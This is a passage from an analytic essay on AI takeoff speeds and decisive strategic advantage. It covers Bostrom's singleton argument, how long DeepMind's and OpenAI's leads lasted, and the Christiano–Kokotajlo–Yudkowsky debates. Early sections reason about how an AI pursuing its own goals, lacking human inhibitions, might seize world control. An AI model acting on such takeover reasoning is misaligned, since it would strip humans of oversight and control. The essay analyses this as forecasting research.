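Governments would likely try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also steal a foreign project, bribe or kidnap its staff, or destroy it. Watching the few best-funded projects would be fairly easy, but preventing all unauthorized work would be much harder because, Bostrom wrote, AI research "requires only a personal computer". This no longer holds for projects that train on the scale of GPT-4, which need a huge number of chips and are therefore easier to find.

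In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for AI breakthroughs, and Bostrom thought they might miss one. The subject might become associated with cranks, or companies might lobby to protect a profitable business. Even a correct warning might not reach anyone willing to act. It took several physicists, and a letter signed by Einstein, to interest Roosevelt in the atomic bomb.

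### From a decisive advantage to a singleton

The chapter's last question is whether a leader able to take over the world would form a singleton, a single decision-making body for the whole world. Under the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this body must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify. A singleton could end arms races, but if it went bad, there would be no other country to overtake it, shelter its refugees or set a better example.

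The American nuclear monopoly is the book's test case. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency where no great power had a veto. Stalin refused because he expected to be outvoted. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike.

Bostrom lists reasons why people with a decisive lead might hold back and asks whether an AI would share them. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and many refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. An AI might not have either inhibition. Human conspirators also have to worry that some of them will turn on the others. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single unified AI does not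 face this risk. A first strike would also be far more tempting to a leader that could disarm every other country without killing anyone than it was to Truman.

This argument is persuasive for an AI acting on its own goals, but less so for a company or an elected government that owns one. Such an owner would keep most of the human inhibitions against taking control, though a large enough technological lead would still make doing so easier.

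### How confident Bostrom was

Bostrom warns in the preface that the book is probably "seriously wrong and misleading" in places he cannot identify, though less so than the alternatives. He does not claim that a breakthrough is near. His firmest predictions are conditional: a takeoff, if one occurs, will likely be explosive, and whoever controls the first superintelligence will probably have a decisive advantage. He calls a leader's victory in a moderate takeoff "a serious possibility" and says that a slow takeoff cannot be excluded. He gives no probability in the chapter that the frontrunner will win. In the 2005 paper, he does call an eventual singleton "more likely true than not", but a singleton could also come from a treaty or gradual political integration.

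In December 2026, the best downloadable model trailed the best public one by three months, which is within the range of lags that Bostrom called typical. A close race is therefore weaker evidence against him than it looks. His prediction of an explosive takeoff is still unsettled.

Bostrom's expectations about who would be in charge have shifted more visibly. In 2014 Bostrom expected governments to nationalize the leading projects. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) sets out a plan in which "one or more corporations" develop human-level AI, with shareholders around the world and government rules for responsible development. The plan is meant to make expropriation less likely, and would work with one leader or several. Bostrom describes the present arrangement as an imperfect and partial version of the plan, and does not claim great conviction that the plan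 is the best option.

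## 2016 to 2026: Go and protein structure, where one team did lead by a wide margin

In the years after *Superintelligence* appeared, DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, twice pulled far ahead of every other AI project, though each time at a single kind of task. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and in 2020 its program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than anyone else's. Both fields already had standard ways of comparing programs, so the length of each lead is easier to estimate than usual.

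### AlphaGo and its successors

A Go player typically has about 250 moves to choose from, so a computer cannot examine every line of play, and nobody had found a good formula for judging which side is ahead. Earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a position by playing random games from it and counting how many each side won, but this method stalled below professional strength. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained the networks on 30 million positions from expert human games and then on games the program played against itself (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

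In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016, when it published the method in *Nature*. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 an improved version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. It starts with a single network that plays at random. A tree search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns to predict those moves and the winner of each game. The improved network guides the next round of searches. One version passed human strength in three days. A larger one, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie, by 89 games to 11.

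AlphaZero followed in December 2017, with a simpler procedure that also worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 at Go. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

This was the closest any real system had come to Yudkowsky's chain reaction, because a better player produced better training games, which produced a better player. But the loop improved only the program's play. It did not change the network's size or the training procedure, which DeepMind's staff had set, and people had to design the larger network that did better.

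### Rivals in Go

The Chinese internet company Tencent began work on a Go program called Fine Art in early 2016, around the time of AlphaGo's first victories. Like AlphaGo, it combined neural networks with tree search. Fine Art reached professional strength by the end of the year, and in March 2017 it won a major computer Go tournament that AlphaGo did not enter. It had also beaten Ke Jie several times online. Tencent was roughly a year behind the AlphaGo that beat Lee, but this is a guess based on the programs' results against people, because they never played each other. DeepMind had also improved AlphaGo by then, and around New Year 2017 the new version won sixty online games in a row against top professionals.

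The lag behind AlphaGo Zero is easier to date. Researchers at Facebook set out to reproduce it in early 2018. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, announced the result on 2 May, a little over six months after DeepMind's paper. Their program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, who had unlimited time for each move. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, called a later model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks. They could not test this in a match because DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained networks. They made no such comparison with the larger network that DeepMind had trained for 40 days.

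DeepMind's lead was longer than six months, because that figure counts only from publication, when other teams could start using the method. DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper to *Nature* in April 2017, so it had the method about a year before Facebook had a program of similar strength.

The paper alone was not enough for rivals to catch up quickly. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that pooled its supporters' computers, used the same published method and in April 2018 was the strongest Go program anyone could download. It lost 198 of 200 games to Facebook's program. Much of that difference was probably due to computing power, since Facebook trained on 2,000 GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training. Leela Zero later reached superhuman strength. *Learning to Play* (2026) records that Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program with the AlphaGo Zero design and a trained network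 that anyone could use.

The advantage of owning thousands of chips did not last long. David Wu worked at Jane Street, where Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2011. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) describes KataGo, a program that overtook Facebook's final model after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. KataGo's run used about 1.4 GPU-years of computing, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so that Facebook's had used. Both teams used the same model of chip, so the reduction came from Wu's better training methods, not from hardware. For example, KataGo learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of a game, which gave it much more to learn from than a win or loss alone.

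### AlphaFold and the distance to the next group

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested computer predictions every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

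The main score for a single protein, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70 percent fall within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2, 98 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 89.5. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) puts a mostly random model at about 20, one with the right overall shape at about 50, and one as accurate as an experimental structure above 95.

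Progress at CASP largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. It resumed when several groups began using deep learning to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids. DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018, at CASP13, and won with AlphaFold. It won by a wider margin than usual, but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. Within a year, academic researchers including David Baker's group at the University of Washington had a more accurate method than AlphaFold, called trRosetta.

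At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. Another CASP measure adds up how many standard deviations each group's predictions were above the average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 2 a total of 244.0 and its closest competitor 92.1, in a field with 145 other entries.

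The predictions were so much better than expected that one assessor, who did not yet know which group had made them, wondered whether the group had cheated. Lupas's laboratory had spent almost a decade failing to solve the structure of one protein from its X-ray data, but solved it easily using the AlphaFold 2 model as a starting point. The other groups' models had the right overall shape but were too inaccurate in detail to be much help.

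DeepMind had replaced a chain of separate steps with a single network trained to go from the sequence to the finished structure. The network also used attention, a technique from language processing that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had publicly proposed training the whole system together after CASP13, and the transformer had made attention famous in 2017. The training data came largely from decades of publicly funded experiments. DeepMind therefore got far ahead using ideas and data that its rivals also had, which suggests that open science does not by itself rule out a large lead.

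### Matching AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind outlined its method at the CASP14 meeting but did not publish the details or the code until July 2021. In the meantime, Baker's group worked partly from the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which it published on the same day DeepMind's paper appeared. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but more accurate than any other method from CASP14. The difference in accuracy hardly mattered to most biologists by then, because they could run AlphaFold 2 itself.

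DeepMind's release did not include the training code. A consortium led by AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University rewrote the system, trained it from scratch and released it as OpenFold in June 2022, with accuracy about equal to AlphaFold 2's. By that measure, matching AlphaFold 2 independently took about 19 months, though DeepMind had ended its own exclusive access after less than eight.

AlphaFold 3 extended prediction to proteins bound to other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs, announced it on 8 May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. This time they published a paper but at first withheld the code. In September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which got 77 percent of protein–drug poses right on a standard test, against 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. MIT researchers followed in November with Boltz-1, which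 also performed at about AlphaFold 3's level. A rival caught up in four months, compared with 19 months for AlphaFold 2, probably because the paper described the design in detail and many more groups now knew how to build such systems.

But whether rivals had matched AlphaFold 3 depends on the task. Aureka AI Research (2026), in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, tested several open models on 164 recently solved structures of antibodies attached to their targets. Chai-1 predicted 16.7 percent of the interfaces acceptably and Boltz-1 predicted 25 percent, while Protenix-v1, a later open model from the Chinese company ByteDance, predicted 50 percent. In February 2026, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* said only that models built on AlphaFold 3's example had come close to fully matching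 it. Rivals lagged AlphaFold 3 by four months on one popular test, and probably by longer across its full range of tasks.

### The field in 2026

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how proteins bind unfamiliar drug-like molecules. The company published a 27-page report of results but did not disclose the method. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that it was an advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4", and that "we know nothing of the details." The blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* complained that outsiders cannot run the system to check the results, and predicted that other companies would become bolder about withholding their software.

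Aureka released an open competitor, OpenDDE, in July. It got 66.4 percent of the antibody interfaces right on the same 164 structures, well ahead of the other open models tested. Aureka describes this as "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but its own comparison by training scale still shows a gap to IsoDDE. The results are also for antibodies, whereas the test that most impressed AlQuraishi was on drug molecules. Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenDDE Online* notes that Aureka does not claim to have optimized the model for drug molecules. Five months is therefore a fair estimate of the time needed to approach one of IsoDDE's abilities, but not to match the whole system.

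IsoDDE could be harder to copy if it depends on data that nobody else has. Isomorphic has tried to get access to drug companies' private structures, but it isn't clear how much, if at all, those structures contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team was still finding large gains in public data. Corso has an obvious interest in this being true, but AlphaFold 2 also managed without private data. It may be a bigger problem for followers if they stop sharing with each other. pharmaphorum's *Aureka offers open-source AI module for drug discovery* lists Boltz-2.1, a successor to Corso's open model, among the closed systems.

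In the public contest, no company dominates as DeepMind did in 2020. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a second jump in 2022, on complexes of several proteins, followed by an apparent plateau in 2024. Many problems remain, including antibodies and proteins that change shape. Mao and Yang's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at CASP17 this autumn, including for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best structure. CASP ranks only the groups that enter, so these wins don't rule out that a private system is further ahead.

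### How long each lead lasted

The table counts from the public result or announcement to the first rival of roughly similar strength.

| Breakthrough | Date | Matched by | Lag | Main cause of catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Fine Art, March 2017 | About 12 months | Published method and a rich competitor |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | About 6 months | Published method and 2,000 GPUs |
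| AlphaFold at CASP13 | December 2018 | trRosetta, November 2019 | About 11 months | Several groups already on the same path |
| AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 | November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | About 19 months | Published method and released code |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | About 4 months, on drug binding | Published method and more experienced rivals |
| IsoDDE | February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026, nearly and on antibodies only | At least 5 months | Public data and earlier open models |

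All the completed lags fall within Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years. If anything, the table understates the leads, because it leaves out the time DeepMind was ahead in private.

### Why DeepMind got ahead and why others caught up

DeepMind had competitors in both fields. In protein structure, it beat well over a hundred entries from a field that had worked on the problem for decades. In Go, Facebook already had its own program before AlphaGo played Lee. DeepMind's competitors mostly lacked a large group of strong machine-learning researchers working full-time on one problem with plenty of computers.

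Computing power mattered more in Go than in biology. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips for several days. DeepMind estimated that AlphaFold 2 needed the equivalent of perhaps 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. A determined rival could have paid for that. Baker's group had less computing power than DeepMind, but it also had to work out the method from a conference talk.

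Both problems also came with a clear score. A Go program wins or loses, and it can play millions of practice games without anyone's help. Protein prediction had known structures to train on and a blind test. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose the problem because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. A team that wanted to dominate pharmaceuticals or win a war would have no such score and would wait much longer to learn whether each change had helped.

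The clear score also helped followers, because they knew exactly what to aim for and when they had reached it. Published papers then showed them how to reach it. Later, better training methods reduced the computation needed, most of all with KataGo, and released code let newcomers skip much of the work. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that many of the groups at CASP in 2024 built AlphaFold 3 into their own methods.

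DeepMind also stopped competing. It retired AlphaGo from matches after the games against Ke Jie in 2017, and it did not enter CASP in 2022. In August 2026 Randolph reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, many of whose members had moved to other work more than a year before. Rivals can catch up much more easily when the leader has published its method and moved on to other work. These cases are therefore weak evidence that rivals would catch a leader that kept its methods secret and kept improving them.

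### A jump ahead without wider power

AlphaFold 2 is good evidence for the first premise of the decisive-lead forecasts, that progress can come in jumps. DeepMind made two such jumps in five years, though Hanson may be right that very lumpy advances are rare. Anyone who had extrapolated from earlier CASP results would have greatly underestimated AlphaFold 2. One team could plausibly surprise everyone again at some other well-defined task.

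These cases are weaker evidence about whether an early lead compounds. AlphaGo could not design a better AlphaGo, and predicting protein structures does not help anyone write machine-learning code. Success brought DeepMind money and recruits, but its rivals also had this ordinary kind of feedback. A system that does AI research could help build its successor, so the way these leads faded is not a reliable guide to what would happen with one. The same limit applies to AlphaZero, which both sides cited in their 2021 argument about whether AI progress would be gradual.

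Neither lead gave DeepMind power over its competitors. Being the best at Go has no military use and little commercial value. DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to use, so Stockfish was still the predominant chess program in 2019. AlphaFold was far more useful, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but DeepMind gave away more than 200 million predicted structures.

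Isomorphic Labs is the better test of whether such a lead can be profitable, because it is trying to keep its advantage. As Christiano expected of a small group with better technology, it works with larger companies instead of trying to replace them. Its agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised another $5 billion, partly to take its first medicines into clinical trials. None had entered trials by then. However accurate its predictions, the company still has to show that the medicines are safe and work in people, which will take years.

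## 2018 to 2021: whether gradual progress rules out a decisive lead

Less than three months after DeepMind published AlphaZero, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that AI as a whole was unlikely to jump ahead as Go programs had. If progress is gradual, a leader's rivals should have systems nearly as good, which would seem to rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo disputed that inference in 2019 and later found a mistake in his own argument. Yudkowsky disputed the premise that progress would be gradual.

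### Why Christiano expected rivals to stay close

A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world a great deal, so someone would build and sell it first. If a project could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected six months of enormous profits. Or they could have used that AI to gain a large military advantage and seize the later project's assets.

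Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so growth would rise from about 3 percent a year to 19 percent before it reached 100 percent. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario of a takeoff within weeks or hours. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

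Christiano wrote that even a crude version of human-level AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in the world of 2018. It would not do so when it actually arrived, he argued, because by then other people would have systems almost as good.

Gradual progress alone does not rule out a decisive lead, because the slightly worse system that comes before a powerful one could be the leader's own previous model, which nobody else has. Rivals stay close only if several of them can see where the technology is going and can afford to follow. Christiano expected the profits from early systems to attract the necessary investment.

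His reasoning is strongest when the project seeking a decisive lead is a company. In a 2019 exchange with Kokotajlo, he argued that a company that refuses to sell its technology has less money for research than competitors that sell theirs. It could not buy more computing power than everyone else combined, because doing so would mean it already accounted for a large share of the world's spending.

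One commenter pointed out that an AI company could avoid part of this by selling access to a system while keeping its methods secret, just as Google makes money from its search algorithms without revealing them.

A large state already controls a sizeable share of the world's spending. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax an economy booming on publicly available AI and spend the money on one secret project. That project could use every public idea as well as its own, and a lack of sales would not make it fall behind. Christiano doubted that a company could gain a decisive lead, but he expected major powers to be able to pull ahead in less and less time as progress sped up.

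### Kokotajlo's reply

Christiano had forecast a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that even if this was right, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo began with how large a lead would have been decisive in the past, using chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been thirty years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. A reader objected that Germany's war economy would have collapsed without the trade it relied on. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken western Europe first. The reader answered that German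 tanks would still have run out of fuel, because the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, conceded that this might be right.

If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in future. Technology projects often have leads that long. Kokotajlo also thought that an AI project could keep its lead for several years. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he expected them to speed up much less than research would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. A secretive project would not necessarily run out of money either, since DeepMind was then losing around a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

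In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading AI companies stop sharing their discoveries, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months equals 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

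### The hoarded-ideas model

In January 2021 Kokotajlo retracted a more important step, the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead throughout the takeoff. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Many commenters had attacked the same step, but as far as he could tell none had caught this mistake.

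In his model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to share each one with everybody or hoard it. Other projects can rediscover a hoarded idea. The more ideas a project has, the faster it finds new ones.

Suppose the leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, and each discovers as many new ideas in a year as it had at the start of that year. If neither shares its ideas, both double their stock every year. After three years the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind.

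Now suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from a pool that is open to everyone. Its stock still doubles every year, but in the first year it discovers only 20 ideas itself and gets the other 180 from the pool. The follower gets the same 180 and, with half as many ideas to build on, discovers 10 of its own. It now has 290 ideas to the leader's 400. The gap grows by a tenth each year, but the pool supplies ideas faster and faster, so the follower needs less and less time to reach the leader's current total.

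| Years from start | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas, all hoarded | Lag | Follower's ideas, 90% from the pool | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 12 months | 290 | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 12 months | 679 | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 12 months | 1,467 | 1.0 month |

The lag here is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current total, if ideas arrive at a steady rate within each year. In Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars on a motorway ramp, the second case adds a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the front car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead measured in time mostly disappears.

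Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is distributed, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes. He said this was nearly the opposite of what he had argued in his first post.

### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, if a project could keep it. A known leader attracts talent and investment, gets data from its users, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. RAND later modelled feedbacks of this kind. Kokotajlo thought they would have to be very strong to outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lag between the leader and its rivals.

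Progress might also be less widely distributed than Christiano assumed. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for this, and his model alone doesn't support it. If the leader in the example above produces 30 percent of its new ideas itself instead of 10 percent, its lead after three years is still under two months, about half the shortest lead he considered sufficient. The company would also need some of those other advantages.

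One commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". If it does depend on ideas, hoarding is more dangerous than the constant lag suggests, because a follower that stays one year behind lacks more and more of the leader's ideas. But this helps the leader much less when most ideas are public. In the shared-pool example, the leader goes from having twice as many ideas as the follower to having 9 percent more.

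Another commenter argued that if leaks stay roughly constant while discovery speeds up, a project can keep more of its ideas secret. Kokotajlo agreed, but didn't know whether this would be enough to offset the shrinking lag. He said only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth. By then Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had become more interested in points of no return, which the world could pass without any single project winning.

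### Yudkowsky's objection that Christiano left out secrets

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat, and in November MIRI (2021), Yudkowsky's institute, published the first transcript. According to Astral Codex Ten, a fast takeoff would give complete control to whoever had the first AI to take off. In the blog's account of a slow takeoff, ordinary political and economic competition would decide most things, though the US and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies would have the most influence.

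Yudkowsky thought Christiano had imagined a world without secrets, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of important truths that people could discover but few have. In Christiano's account, someone will always have spent a hundred million dollars on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else spends a billion, because everyone can see that it will be profitable. Yudkowsky thought real inventors often succeed outside the crowded part of a field, where too few people are working for their efforts to overlap. Many companies had invested in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team with the size and resources of AlphaGo's was building a similar system.

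The Wright brothers were one of his examples. The world spent a great deal on transport, yet two people with a wind tunnel built the first powered aeroplane, and nobody had flown a slightly worse one the year before. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane was of little use, which he thought was also why so few people had worked on flight at first. Aeroplanes had to improve greatly before they mattered, and by then an industry was building them.

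Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars to build the bomb, and guessed that it took a few more years and tens of billions more for the bomb to become a significantly cheaper way to destroy things. The United States also accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. The bomb is therefore a reasonable precedent for a great power pulling ahead by surprise, but a poor one for a small company doing so.

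Yudkowsky also doubted that investors are as efficient as Christiano's argument requires. He said that even stock markets, which have far more participants than AI research, had reacted late to Covid. He added that heavy investment does not always close a gap, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was ahead of rivals that also spent billions. Christiano expected Nvidia to lose the tenfold markup he thought it charged on its AI chips. Nvidia's profits have instead grown enormously, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But Nvidia sells to competing AI developers, so its long lead in chips has not put any one of them far ahead.

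They also disagreed about AlphaZero. Christiano's best guess was that it had arrived about ten years ahead of the previous trend in Go. He attributed this to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers, and thought such a jump could not happen again once AI was a trillion-dollar industry.

### What each expected to see before the end

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that could go through an intelligence explosion in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano guessed that the time required would halve each year, which would put about 13 years between the two systems, so the slower explosion would be over long before the faster one could begin. Yudkowsky thought the two systems might arrive less than two years apart, in which case the faster one could overtake the slower. He expected a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction,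 where a small improvement in design produces a huge change in what the system does.

Steady progress can also have sudden effects. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A rival four months behind would have an AI at about 139 when the leader's reached 200. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what an AI at 200 can do that one at 139 cannot, and the smoothness of the curve does not determine that.

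Christiano made most of the predictions. He expected coding assistants to start out almost useless and steadily become more valuable, and he expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, with successive doublings taking a year, then six months, then three. He estimated that around $10 trillion in total would be spent on the way to transformative AI. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI from changing the economy much, and thought the world might end before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. He conceded that if spending on single projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean towards Christiano's view. The largest companies' spending on AI has since gone well beyond that amount.

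They also disagreed about GPT-3. Christiano thought that developers could reach an AI capable of improving itself by enlarging such models and making modest adjustments. Yudkowsky thought the design would need at least one major new component. One team could find such a component and keep it to itself, whereas any company with enough money can build a larger model once a competitor has shown that it works.

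Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on any measurable quantity Yudkowsky chose. They did not agree on one that September, partly because Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before the end. As Christiano complained, this makes Yudkowsky's forecast hard to test in advance.

The economic part of Christiano's own forecast is weak. He expected world output to double within a four-year period before automated researchers could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help. AI agents can now run many such experiments, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than that. AI can evidently advance a long way before the rest of the economy responds, so governments that rely on an economic boom to warn them may be warned late. Rival developers are less likely to be surprised, because they can test the leader's products as soon as they go on sale.

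## 2020 to 2024: how long GPT-3 and GPT-4 stayed ahead

GPT-3 was more than a year old when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2021, and the public still had access to hardly anything better. OpenAI gained a second long lead in 2023, with GPT-4. These two leads resemble the forecasts more than DeepMind's leads in Go and protein structure do, because one language model can do many kinds of work. Their length is also harder to measure, because language models have no equivalent of a Go match or a blind contest, and developers often finished a model long before they announced it.

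### The first models to match GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in late May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and learned to predict text by training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This training took about ten times as much computation as that of earlier language models. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, with no further training.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months after GPT-3. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling Language Models* that Gopher scored 60.0 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, against 43.9 percent for GPT-3. They date Gopher to December 2020, but DeepMind published nothing about it until December 2021 and never released it.

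The first rival that outsiders could use was probably Jurassic-1, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs began offering in August 2021. Rae and colleagues say it generally outperformed GPT-3 at about the same size. Megatron-Turing, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored 47.9 percent on a high-school reading test, barely above GPT-3's 46.8 and well below Gopher's 71.6.

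Downloadable models took much longer to catch up with GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on 3. But Meta gave the full-size version only to researchers who applied for it, so it was not strictly an open-weight model. In November 2022 Ben Cottier, who wrote Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, was still 90 percent confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

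That probably changed in March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA a week after its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives LLaMA's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, as 84.2 percent. The best language model of late 2021 had scored 80.2 percent.

### Why capable rivals took so long

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that enlarging a language model would bring large and predictable gains. After GPT-3 demonstrated this, they built several such models of their own. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

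This supports Yudkowsky's view that a field full of well-funded competitors can miss important truths. Cottier estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million, which Google could easily have afforded. But OpenAI then published the insight, so this particular secret could not keep OpenAI ahead for long.

Cost was an obstacle for smaller groups. Computing for GPT-3 cost roughly $49 million, including failed runs and preliminary experiments. Meta spent only about $6 million on OPT two years later, helped by more efficient chips and free software for training large models. Meta trained OPT on 992 GPUs, and hardware failures still forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022.

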